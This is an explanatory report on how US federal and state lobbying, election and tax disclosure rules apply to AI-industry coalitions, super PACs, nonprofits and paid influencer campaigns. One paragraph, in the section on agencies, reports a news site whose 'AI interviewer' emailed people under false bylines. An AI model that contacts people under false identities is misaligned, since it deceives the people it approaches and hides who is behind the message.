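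Plautz and Snider reported that Kyrsten Sinema, the former senator who co-chairs the coalition, was promoting AI infrastructure in local communities, where some politicians resented it. Burke (2026) argued in *Kyrsten Sinema Has Become Schrödinger's Lobbyist*, published that December in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, that she seems to be flouting lobbying regulations. Under the LDA, she would be a lobbyist only if she contacted covered federal officials and met the 20 percent test. Her title and speeches to zoning boards, however many she gave, would not be enough. Other rules, including those of states and cities, could apply to her local work.

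The American Innovators Network represents startups, or "Little Tech". In its launch statement, it named its partners as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and three young companies, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. It reported that by April 2026 it had added two dozen more partners and more than doubled in size (American Innovators Network, 2026). These announcements are voluntary and don't include dollar amounts.

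The network's federal filings began much later than its advocacy. It had a registered lobbyist in Virginia by February 21, 2025, according to VPAP's *American Innovators Network*, a page based on the state's official records. Its first federal registration, by the firm S-3 Group, took effect almost 13 months later, on March 17, 2026. A second firm, Franklin Square Group, which also represents the AI Integrators Council, registered to lobby for the network in July. The delay doesn't suggest a violation, since the network may have lobbied only state governments in its first year.

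Congress.wiki, which summarizes lobbying filings, describes S-3 Group's work for the network as lobbying on preemption of AI rules and lists no spending for the first report. That report could cover only the last two weeks of March. Since firms don't enter amounts below $5,000, a zero in a database doesn't always mean the client paid nothing.

A coalition's name is a poor guide to its members. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, is a partner in a network for small startups and a member of the AI Infrastructure Coalition alongside Google, Meta and Microsoft. By Tanglis and O'Grady's count, the firm also had 42 lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Public filings can't be used to work out how much it spends through all three channels combined. A company's own total includes the lobbying share of its dues but doesn't show how much went to each group.

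Standing associations reveal their total spending more readily than their members' shares. The Data Center Coalition's disclosures show that it spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2025 (Spotlight PA, 2026). Its *DCC Members* page lists the companies that own or operate data centers in four tiers, called executive, board, partner and general. The names suggest that members in the higher tiers pay more and have more say, but the page doesn't list dues or explain who makes lobbying decisions.

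In 2026 the coalition opposed a bill that would direct states to consider new policies to keep data centers from raising electricity rates. E&E News' *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* reported that the coalition came out against the latest version after lawmakers narrowed it to cover only data centers, not other large electricity users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members, but the public record doesn't show which of them wanted the coalition to oppose the bill.

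An empty list of affiliated organizations can also mislead. S-3 Group lobbies for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and two of the lobbyists on that account also work for the American Innovators Network. S-3 Group (2026) reported $60,000 from NetChoice for the second quarter, with AI among the issues, and no affiliated organizations. But registrants use that part of a quarterly report to update earlier filings, so the blank may mean only that nothing changed. A reader would have to check the original registration, which took effect in 2021, to see whether it listed any affiliated organizations.

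The same limits apply to groups that oppose AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyright from AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Readers know roughly whose interests these associations serve, but the form doesn't list a record label's share of the cost unless the label is a foreign entity under the LDA.

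The AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that warns of risks from uncontrolled superintelligence, hired the firm Skyline Capitol and reported $130,000 across four filings, according to Congress.wiki. The affiliation test applies to the network even though it isn't a coalition. If another nonprofit gave it more than $5,000 in a quarter for lobbying and helped choose its strategy, Skyline Capitol would have to name that nonprofit or cite a web page that names it. The firm would not have to name an individual donor who did the same.

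### Foreign members

Congress wrote a stricter rule for foreign entities, a term that can cover people as well as companies and governments. The registrant must list a foreign entity that meets any one of three conditions:

- It owns at least 20 percent of the client or of an affiliated organization.
- It plans, supervises, controls, directs, finances or subsidizes the activities of either one, directly or indirectly, in whole or in major part.
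- It is an affiliate of either one and has a direct interest in the outcome of the lobbying.

A foreign member can therefore be listed on the form solely because of its funding. If a US company pays half of a coalition's budget and attends only the annual meeting, the registrant doesn't have to name it. If a Japanese company does the same, the registrant must name it and report the amount of any contribution over $5,000 to the lobbying. The website option doesn't apply to foreign entities.

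A lobbying firm may have to disclose several companies because of their ownership links to a client. In one of the guidance's examples, a foreign company wholly owns the client, a second foreign company owns the first, and a third owns the second. The firm must disclose all three, even if only the company at the bottom of the chain has spoken to the lobbyists.

In its registration for the AI Integrators Council, Franklin Square Group listed Atlassian's San Francisco office as an affiliated organization. It also named Atlassian's Australian parent company and its two founders, Mike Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar, as foreign entities, and reported a contribution and ownership share of zero for each. The zeros are probably right, since the US office may pay the bill and nobody owns shares in a coalition. The registration therefore names two individuals who reportedly paid nothing but gives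 no amounts for the eight companies that fund the lobbying.

The stricter treatment of foreign entities continues after registration. If a listed foreign entity has an interest in the issues on an LD-2, the registrant must describe that interest, even in a quarter when the entity paid less than $5,000. A lobbyist who writes to a covered official must also disclose that the client is foreign, but in conversation has to disclose this only if the official asks.

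The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) could test these rules. It launched in September as a nationwide coalition of labor and business to promote the growth of data centers. OpenAI, the US investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investment group SoftBank formed it, and its first job is to stop states from blocking data centers, according to Cawley (2026) in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. Lobbying state governments would not require federal registration. But if the alliance hired lobbyists to approach Congress, and SoftBank covered a third of its costs without helping to plan the lobbying, the LD-1 would probably have to name SoftBank and the amount it contributed. Blackstone could contribute the same share on the same terms without being named.

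## Advertising, influencers and nonprofits that do not name donors

Organizations also try to change the law through grassroots lobbying, which uses advertisements, videos and ready-made letters to get the public to put pressure on officials. It can cost far more than hiring a lobbying firm, and the LDA covers almost none of it. Tax law, election law and broadcasting rules each require some disclosure, but in different places and often long after the campaign.

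### Advertising under the LDA

The LDA exempts anything in the mass media, so an advertisement isn't a lobbying contact. It usually doesn't count as preparation for one either, since its audience is the public.

The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House illustrate this with the example of a registered corporation that wants a bypass around a city. Its federal and state lobbyists write a joint plan for getting the road built. The corporation hires one firm to help produce the plan and another to place advertisements urging local people to contact their representatives. It must report the whole cost of producing the plan, including the state lobbyists' time, because it intended to use the plan in federal lobbying. It doesn't report the advertising fees. If the plan cost $40,000 and the advertisements $2 million, the quarterly report would include the $40,000 but not the $2 million.

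The exclusion also affects who has to register. Hours spent on an advertising campaign don't normally count toward the 20 percent test, and an agency that only places advertisements employs no lobbyists. An organization could therefore spend $10 million urging people to call Congress about an AI bill and file nothing under the LDA, as long as nobody lobbied directly on its behalf. Some states require reports on such campaigns when they concern state bills, and reformers have proposed a similar federal rule.

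Registrants that calculate their expenses with the tax-law definitions must count advertising, but that method applies only to organizations that already employ a lobbyist. The LD-2 also shows only total expenses, so a reader who sees $3 million can't tell whether $2.5 million of it paid for television time.

### A campaign in four layers

In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering TikTok and Instagram creators $5,000 a video to talk about AI and China, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*. SM4 was working for Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI and national rules that override state laws. Each participant has different disclosure obligations.

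| Participant | What it files | When the public can see it | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | Donors and payees, with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Up to seven months after a gift, but within two days for large sums spent on a candidate | The committee's name on its election advertisements |
| Build American AI (nonprofit) | A tax return without donors' names, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Up to 22 months after a payment | Its name on its own television advertisements |
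| SM4 (agency) | Nothing about the campaign | Never | Nothing |
| Influencer | Nothing about the campaign | Never | The video, in some cases with an "ad" label |

### Leading the Future's donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. In October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, started running advertisements for candidates who favor data centers.

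The donors to these committees are public. *Leading the Future*, a page of the Citation Needed tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from FEC filings, shows that the network raised $80.8 million, about 93 percent of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

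The public learned of the first gifts late because a super PAC that reports quarterly in election years reports only twice in other years. Andreessen and Horowitz made their first payments on August 22, 2025, but the committee did not have to report them until January 31, 2026. They made their second payments on February 11, and the committee had to report those in April. Super PACs must report spending on candidates sooner, within 48 hours for any sum of $10,000 or more, and within 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election.

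Viewers see only the name of the committee that bought the advertisement. Think Big's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress. Its advertisements accused him of helping immigration enforcement because he had once worked for the data-analysis company Palantir, as *The Influence Machine* recounts. Think Big raised just $5.5 million itself but spent far more, with money from Leading the Future. A viewer would have had to look up Think Big to find Leading the Future, and then look up Leading the Future to find its named donors, who include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

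Leading the Future and its affiliates, including nonprofits, said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but the super PAC's filings for that year show $50.1 million (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026). By April the announced figure had passed $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). *The Influence Machine* describes the $140 million as "contributions and commitments", so some of the difference may be pledges that donors hadn't yet paid. Some may be gifts to the nonprofit, but only the network knows how much of the difference each accounts for.

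It can also be hard to tell where the money went. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept. According to the summary, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this violates FEC disclosure rules. A super PAC must name its payees, but if a payee passes the money on to advertising agencies, readers see a new corporation's name and learn little about who did the work.

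### What Build American AI has to reveal

Leading the Future's organizers launched Build American AI in late 2025 to promote the AI industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. A person familiar with the plans said the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

As a 501(c)(4), Build American AI files a public annual tax return, Form 990. The form lists a nonprofit's total income and spending, its officers, its grants to other organizations, and the five contractors it paid most, if they received more than $100,000. It doesn't name donors, and since 2020 a 501(c)(4) hasn't had to give their names even to the IRS.

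The return also becomes available long after the spending. If Build American AI's tax year is the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, or in November 2027 with an automatic extension. A payment to SM4 in April 2026 could therefore go undisclosed for 19 months. Even then, the return would name SM4 only if the firm was among the five highest-paid contractors, and it wouldn't name any influencer who received $5,000.

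The influencer campaign would not by itself require Build American AI to register under the LDA, even if the scripts had told viewers to call their senators. Only direct lobbying could lead to a filing, and that filing would not have to name individual American donors.

Election law covers a nonprofit's advertisements if they urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. It also covers television and radio advertisements that merely name a federal candidate shortly before an election, if the group spends more than $10,000. An advertisement that praises American AI and names no candidate falls outside both rules.

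Broadcasting law goes further by requiring television and radio stations to tell the audience who paid for an advertisement. If the advertisement concerns a national legislative issue, they must also put the buyer's name, its officers or directors, and the price in a public file. A reporter can therefore find out within days what Build American AI paid a station for a commercial about federal AI legislation. But the file lists the nonprofit, not its donors, and these rules don't cover TikTok or Instagram.

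### The videos

The influencer campaign became public because SM4 offered a place in it to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid political influence online. She described the offer in WIRED in May 2026, and other creators confirmed receiving similar ones. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, reproduces parts of her article in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

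An SM4 staff member told creators that the client wanted them to mention China and America and "why beating China is so important". In one sample script, the speaker has just learned that China might obtain personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. The script ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" According to its briefing document, Build American AI began with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and then wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers.

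Lorenz found two Instagram posts from early April that fit Build American AI's campaign. In one, a creator explained how AI helped her stay organized. In the other, a creator with 412,000 followers said it was important to invest in American AI. Both creators labeled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser or mentioned the campaign.

The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose paid endorsements, but its rules are about marketing products and services. They may not fully apply to a paid opinion on national AI policy, particularly when a nonprofit is paying. The law may not have required the "ad" label on these posts.

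The campaign scripts that Lorenz published also didn't ask viewers to do anything about a bill. That would matter if Build American AI were a registrant and used the tax-law method, which counts attempts to influence the public on legislation. Build American AI could argue that a video about competition with China isn't about legislation, although it was campaigning for Congress to override state AI laws.

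Using agencies can also let the client deny responsibility. *The Influence Machine* summarizes an April report by Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, about a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston found that the site had published 94 articles since late December with no named editors or owner, and that a detection tool classified 69 percent as entirely machine-generated. The site also used an "AI interviewer" that emailed people under false bylines. One recipient was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Johnston traced the site to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network.

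According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, Leading the Future replied that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. That may be true, but outsiders can't use filings to check, because neither election law nor tax law generally requires an organization to list the subcontractors its vendors hire.

### A company's money and its executives' money

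The Tech Oversight Project's headline describes the network as funded by OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. The link to Palantir in the public accounts is a gift from Lonsdale, a co-founder, rather than from the company.

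The law treats OpenAI and the Brockmans as different donors. The Brockmans gave the $25 million, so the super PAC's FEC report lists them, along with Greg Brockman's employer and job title. It would list OpenAI if the company had given the money. The tracker groups donations by related company, which is useful to readers but makes it easy to describe the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's. Accounts of Andreessen Horowitz's donations differ in the same way. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future described the firm as a donor, while the tracker's list of contributions names its two founders.

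OpenAI's denial can be partly checked. The filings support it for Leading the Future, since the company does not appear among the top donors. No public filing would show whether OpenAI had given money to Build American AI. But that nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, told a reporter by text message on May 3 that the project had four funders and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the message, and OpenAI continued to deny funding the group.

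Leamer was in a position to know who paid him. But he might have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as many people in Washington do. A single text message is also weak evidence against a flat denial from a company that would risk a lot by lying. The donor list would settle the question, but it is private.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders helped create the network. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about it with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane said he was not involved in its daily operations or decisions and had given it no feedback since it launched. In its June statement, OpenAI also denied directing the group or having "visibility into their operations".

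OpenAI staff have also questioned the company's relationship with Leading the Future, and pressed Lehane about it at a meeting in May, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). A well-known employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that the super PAC and OpenAI's policy team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants, because OpenAI's top executives fund it. If Kasten is right, the personal gifts gave the network some of the company's influence even though the company paid nothing.

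### The Targeted Victory network

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the careers of several people running these groups to one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative who is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Moffatt also became a senior executive at Stagwell, Targeted Victory's parent company.

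Leamer was Targeted Victory's vice president of public affairs before he ran Build American AI. He also runs the Digital First Project, which belongs to the nonprofit American Resolve, whose president once worked at Targeted Victory. Company filings list Jill Barclay, a former managing director of Targeted Victory, as Build American AI's president. Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and registered to lobby on AI.

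Arnold's name is in LDA filings, Barclay's is in company filings, and the name of American Resolve's president is in a tax return. None of these forms requires filers to report how the organizations are connected, so Transformer had to work that out from people's job histories.

Shared staff don't prove that one firm controls the groups. Political consultants often move between campaigns and take their methods with them. Stand With Crypto, which a Targeted Victory vice president ran, scored politicians on their support for cryptocurrency. Build American AI asks candidates for their views on AI policy in a questionnaire that might serve a similar purpose. Still, the connections make it harder to regard a super PAC, an issue group and a venture firm's lobbyist as independent voices when they argue for the same federal law.

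Targeted Victory has also worked on campaigns whose sponsor the public couldn't see. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that Meta had hired the firm to turn public opinion against its competitor TikTok.

### American Edge Project

Meta had used a nonprofit, American Edge Project, in this way before AI regulation became a major issue. The group opposed new antitrust rules for technology companies before turning to AI in 2024. Between February and June of that year, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements about AI regulation, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw them.

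Many of the advertisements asked people to send their representatives a template letter against "anti-innovation legislation", though the advertisements didn't identify a bill. This is grassroots lobbying, like the advertising in the bypass example, so its cost doesn't count under the LDA. Transformer could study the advertisements because Meta, as a company policy, keeps a public library of political advertisements on its platforms. The library gives spending in ranges but doesn't show who funds the advertiser.

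Tax records and CNBC reporting showed that Meta gave American Edge $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. American Edge received another $47.5 million in the 2021–22 fiscal year, and its tax return doesn't name the source. The earlier gifts make it reasonable to suspect Meta, but the return doesn't prove it. American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, said its campaign was about the threat to America's technological lead, especially from China. Build American AI's influencers used much the same argument two years later.

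Meta has since put money into elections more openly, through committees it is publicly known to fund. By early February 2026 it had set up two super PACs with $65 million to support technology-friendly candidates in state races, according to Politico reporting cited in American Promise's *Campaign Finance Roundup February 2026* (2026).

### Anthropic and Public First

Advocates of stricter AI rules built a similar structure. Public First has a super PAC for each party and an affiliated 501(c)(4), Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million and announced the gift, although the law didn't require it to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network, according to Sledge.

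Anthropic's gift came with a condition that Public First Action could not use it to influence federal elections. The gift could still have that effect indirectly, because if it pays for salaries and issue advertising, Public First Action can send more of its other donors' money to super PACs.

The main gap on this side is the names of those other donors. By spring 2026 Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, according to *The Influence Machine*, which draws on a Transformer investigation. A super PAC that receives this money lists Public First Action as the contributor in its FEC report. Public First Action, which names "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, does not name its donors in its tax return.

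Leading the Future's election money is better disclosed than this part of Public First's funding, because its largest donors gave directly to a super PAC and the FEC published their names. Disclosure differs less for issue advertising. The public knows of one large donor to Public First Action, because Anthropic chose to announce its donation, and knows of none for certain at Build American AI. If Public First Action hired SM4 to recruit influencers who favor safety laws, it would file the same kind of tax return as Build American AI, and viewers would see the same label.

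The gift is also missing from Anthropic's lobbying reports, which follow the LDA's own definitions and so leave out money that a nonprofit spends on persuading the public. The gift is more than six times what the company reported for all of 2025, so its LD-2s omit most of its political spending. OpenAI's reports likewise omit the Brockmans' $25 million.

### Spending up to the November 2026 election

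AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, the network that opposes stronger rules, spent $37.6 million of that. The other $41 million or so came from groups that favor stronger rules and any smaller committees, so advocates of stronger rules probably spent at least as much on these races as Leading the Future.

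The most expensive contest was Bores's primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Among candidates in those races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

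Other published totals cover different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which cryptocurrency accounts for about $170 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and "dark money" groups, its term for groups that spend on elections without naming their donors. The center, which campaigns for stricter limits on money in politics, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors and combines the companies' gifts with those of their executives.

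The $180 million is what donors gave and the $79 million is what committees spent on particular candidates, so the gap of about $100 million isn't all hidden money. Leading the Future alone finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. It also spent about $23 million on costs other than direct candidate spending, which it itemized by payee in its FEC reports. But the $79 million leaves out issue advertising by nonprofits, including the $10 million or more that Build American AI planned to spend by the spring and whatever it paid for influencers' videos.

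## How US state laws treat consultants, campaigns and coalitions

A company can lobby on AI bills in Sacramento or Albany without reporting it federally, because the LDA does not count state officials as covered officials. Yet states have made most of the binding AI law in the United States. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. In 2025, Texas passed a narrower AI law, and California and New York enacted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place safety duties on developers of the most advanced models.

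These states' lobbying statutes differ on how much work makes someone a lobbyist, whether an advertising campaign counts as lobbying, and whether the client has to file anything. California and New York require more disclosure than federal law does, particularly about advertising and coalitions.

### Who counts as a lobbyist in California

California has separate tests for outside consultants and employees, which the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) explains in its *Lobbying Manual* (2019). A contract lobbyist is someone who earns $2,000 or more in a calendar month for "direct communication" with state officials on behalf of anyone other than their employer. An in-house lobbyist is an employee who spends at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month on direct communication. The $2,000 figure was still current in September, when Nakano (2026) summarized the law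 for the commissioners in *Legislative Update*.

California's contract test does not depend on how much other work the consultant does. The former Senate committee director in the earlier example charged an AI developer $500 an hour and stayed off the federal register because most of her time went on other work. If she had done the same work in Sacramento, her two calls, which took two hours in total, would have counted for $1,000. Preparation time also counts, so two hours of preparation in the same month would have brought her to $2,000 and made her a lobbyist. California has no minimum number of contacts, so a single one-hour call with three hours of preparation would have had the same result.

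The consultant would also have trouble arguing that she was just under the limit. If a client pays someone $2,000 or more in a month for services that include any direct communication, the FPPC can presume that the whole payment was for direct communication. The consultant then has to show otherwise with bills, receipts or testimony. The commission adopted this rule in 2016. Political Law Briefing's *California Cracking Down on Lobbyist Registrations* (2016) reports that the commission's chair, Jodi Remke, called the rule the "first step" in cracking down on "shadow lobbying". The LDA has no such presumption.

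California also adds up payments from different clients. In one of the manual's examples, a consultant receives $1,500 from a company and $700 from a trade association to talk to legislators. Together the payments exceed the $2,000 threshold, so he must register and both clients must file reports.

California's definition of direct communication is broader than the LDA's definition of lobbying contact in some ways and narrower in others. It includes testimony to the legislature, which the LDA leaves out, and talking to agency staff who make direct recommendations to the agency's head or board members. A consultant who tries to influence career officials drafting an AI regulation could therefore qualify in California but not under the LDA. However, California doesn't count testimony that becomes part of the public record of an agency's rulemaking, or attempts to win a state contract or permit.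 A salesperson who spends months persuading a California department to buy an AI system isn't a lobbyist there, although similar talks with a covered federal official would be lobbying contacts.

Another exception treats employees and contractors differently. An employee who joins the company's lobbyist at a meeting as a subject matter expert is not engaged in direct communication, and the FPPC extends this exception to members of a genuine trade association. An engineer from an AI company could therefore explain model testing to a senator's staff alongside TechNet's lobbyist without any of the time counting. The FPPC doesn't extend the exception to someone from a public relations firm who discusses the client's positions at the same meeting. The same would probably apply to a self-employed contractor like the one TechNet advertised for, so the contractor's pay would count if they spoke at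 the meeting but not if they stayed silent.

### What the client has to file

Under the LDA, a company that hires an outside firm and has no lobbyists of its own files nothing. In California, any client that hires a lobbying firm becomes a "lobbyist employer" and must file its own quarterly report, however little it pays. The lobbying firm also reports the fee. In a 2026 update, the FPPC said it expects the firm's description of a payment to match the client's, so readers can check the two reports against each other.

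In California, a lobbying firm's report lists each client, the fee for the quarter, and the bills or regulations on which the firm "actively lobbied". Under the FPPC manual's instructions, a firm shouldn't list a bill that it only monitored. The firm also reports only state lobbying. If a client pays $50,000, of which $15,000 is for a state bill, $10,000 for a similar bill in Congress and $25,000 for a lawsuit, the firm reports $15,000. Federal totals that follow the tax-law definitions, by contrast, combine federal and state lobbying.

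A client must be disclosed even if it hires lobbyists through an intermediary. In the manual's example, a company hires a public relations firm, which hires a lobbying firm to work on a tax bill. The company and the lobbying firm must both file, and both must report that the payments went through the public relations firm. The public relations firm does not have to register or report, because it hasn't lobbied anyone.

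Drafting is easier to keep out of the records. A company that hires a lobbying firm only to monitor or draft legislation is not a lobbyist employer. An AI developer with no other lobbying in the state could pay a firm to rewrite a chatbot bill, give the text to a friendly trade association, and report nothing about the firm's work. But if the developer authorizes the firm to lobby on substantially the same subject within a year, the firm must report the earlier drafting fees.

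### Campaigns without a lobbyist

California requires disclosure of some advertising that the LDA does not cover. Anyone who hires no lobbyist but spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulations must file a report as a "$5,000 filer". The FPPC's *Lobbying Rules* gives the example of an advertisement or mailing that urges people to contact their legislators about a pending bill.

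Companies and nonprofits that file California's quarterly lobbying report must name anyone they paid $2,500 or more that quarter, with the amount and a code for its main purpose, according to the FPPC fact sheet *Lobbying* (2016). There are codes for advertising, polling and research, consultants, and "public affairs", which covers grassroots campaigns and social media messaging. Lobbyist employers must fill in the same form. If a nonprofit like Build American AI paid SM4 $200,000 for videos telling Californians to call their state senators about an AI bill, SM4's name and the $200,000 would be public within about four months.

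Employers must also use the form to report the pay of any employee who isn't a lobbyist but spends at least 10 percent of their time in a month on lobbying-related work, including research for lobbyists. According to the fact sheet, employers can give the business's address instead of an employee's home address, which implies that they list these employees individually. Many corporate policy staff who never appear in federal filings could therefore appear in California's.

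Filers report most payments under a single code, which can hide what the money bought. In one of the fact sheet's examples, a company pays a firm $100,000 for commercials about a crime bill, including $10,000 for advice on strategy. The company reports the whole amount as advertising, so a reader would not know that the firm had also advised on lobbying.

The rule also depends on what the advertisement tells people to do. It covers payments for urging others to communicate with state officials, which SM4's sample scripts about China and "Team USA" did not do. A campaign that builds sympathy for the industry while a bill is pending, without asking anyone to call officials, probably doesn't have to be reported unless it supports the group's other lobbying. American Edge Project's template letters would count if they went to state legislators. In either case, the report shows the group that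 paid for the advertisements but not the group's donors.

### California's coalitions

California requires lobbying coalitions to disclose all their members, whereas the LDA normally lets a coalition be named in place of its members. If ten or more people or organizations pool money mainly to lobby, the state treats them as a lobbying coalition, which must register and report. An FPPC regulation, *Reports by Lobbying Coalitions Which Are Lobbyist Employers*, requires the coalition to list every member's name and address and the amount the member paid that quarter and in total since the two-year legislative session began. The list includes members that don't sit on a strategy committee.

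In California, a group with fewer than ten members has no collective status, so each member is a lobbyist employer and files its own reports. Americans for Practical AI, the invented coalition in the earlier table, has three members. Its federal form would name only the model developer, without the amount it paid. If the coalition lobbied in Sacramento, all three companies would have to file, and readers could see that the developer paid 90 percent. Any individual who shared the cost, such as a company's founder, would also have to file.

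The FPPC has enforced the ten-member rule. In December 2012 it fined the lobbyist Lori Kammerer and her firm over a letter she sent to legislators for the Coalition of Small and Disabled Businesses. Burns and Woodson (2013), lawyers at the firm Wiley, note that the coalition didn't have ten paying members when it began filing reports.

Trade associations are the main way around these rules. A permanent association that does more for its members than lobby isn't a lobbying coalition. It files as a single lobbyist employer, and its members don't have to report ordinary dues, even if the association spends part of them on lobbying. But if it charges each member a special fee of $6,000 in one quarter to hire a lobbying firm, every member that pays must file a report. An AI company that wanted to keep its name out of a fight over a bill would do better to pay higher regular dues than to contribute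 to a special fund.

### New York's threshold and its treatment of advertising

New York applies a single money threshold to everyone, regardless of how they divide their time. The state's *Lobbyist Statement of Registration* rule requires lobbyists to register once they receive or spend, or expect to receive or spend, more than $5,000 for lobbying in a calendar year. The total includes pay and expenses across all of a lobbyist's work, so five clients who each pay $1,100 would trigger registration. Lobbyists report every two months, and clients above the threshold file their own reports twice a year.

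New York's law also covers lobbying of local governments, unlike California's. This matters for data centers because city councils and county boards often decide on land and tax breaks. A developer's consultant who lobbies a California county about a data center falls under the county's own rules, if it has any. In New York, the same work may appear in the state's public database.

Grassroots lobbying counts toward the threshold. Under New York's regulations, an advertisement is lobbying if it concerns a government decision that the law covers, takes a clear position, and calls on the public to contact officials. As in California, the call to action is essential, so an advertisement that only praises AI doesn't count.

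These reports can reveal both total spending and payments to individual contractors. Clients spent a record $384.8 million on lobbying state and local government in New York in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026). The biggest spender was the Coalition for New York's Future, a group that the business organization Partnership for New York City had revived. It spent $3.6 million, including more than $1 million on design and social media advertising from the company Project Applecart. Homeowners for Financial Empowerment, which wants looser limits on short-term rentals, paid Manhattan Strategies $2.3 million for social media advertising, printing and consulting. Neither campaign was about AI, but an AI campaign would have to report its spending in the same way.

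City & State reports that Airbnb backs Homeowners for Financial Empowerment, a group whose name suggests that its members are homeowners. New York's rules on sources of funding determine whether official records also show this kind of backer.

### Sources of funding in New York

New York requires an organization that lobbies for itself or hires lobbyists to disclose who funded the lobbying if it spends more than $15,000 a year on lobbying in the state and that lobbying makes up at least 3 percent of its total spending. The organization must name every source that gave more than $2,500 toward the lobbying, and the amount, according to the text of the law published by the New York State Senate. The state lowered the two dollar thresholds in 2016, from $50,000 and $5,000, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

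The 3 percent test favors large national groups. A nonprofit with a $20 million budget could spend $500,000 lobbying against an AI bill in Albany without having to name its donors, because that is only 2.5 percent of its spending. A local group with a $2 million budget would have to name its donors if it spent the same amount, which is 25 percent of its spending. An AI company that lobbies in its own name also rarely has to list investors or customers as sources, because lobbying in one state is a tiny part of its costs.

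The regulations require a coalition that files its own client report to disclose its sources once it passes the spending threshold. But if a member contributes only dues, under the text on Justia, the coalition reports that contribution as $0. A reader may therefore learn that a company belongs to a coalition but not how much it paid. California discloses the amount paid by each member of a lobbying coalition, but not the amount each member pays in trade association dues.

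Charities with 501(c)(3) status are also exempt. Other organizations can ask the state to keep a source confidential if disclosure could lead to harm or harassment, and an independent hearing officer can review a refusal. An AI safety group and an industry group could both use this exemption, but each would have to show that its donors faced a real risk.

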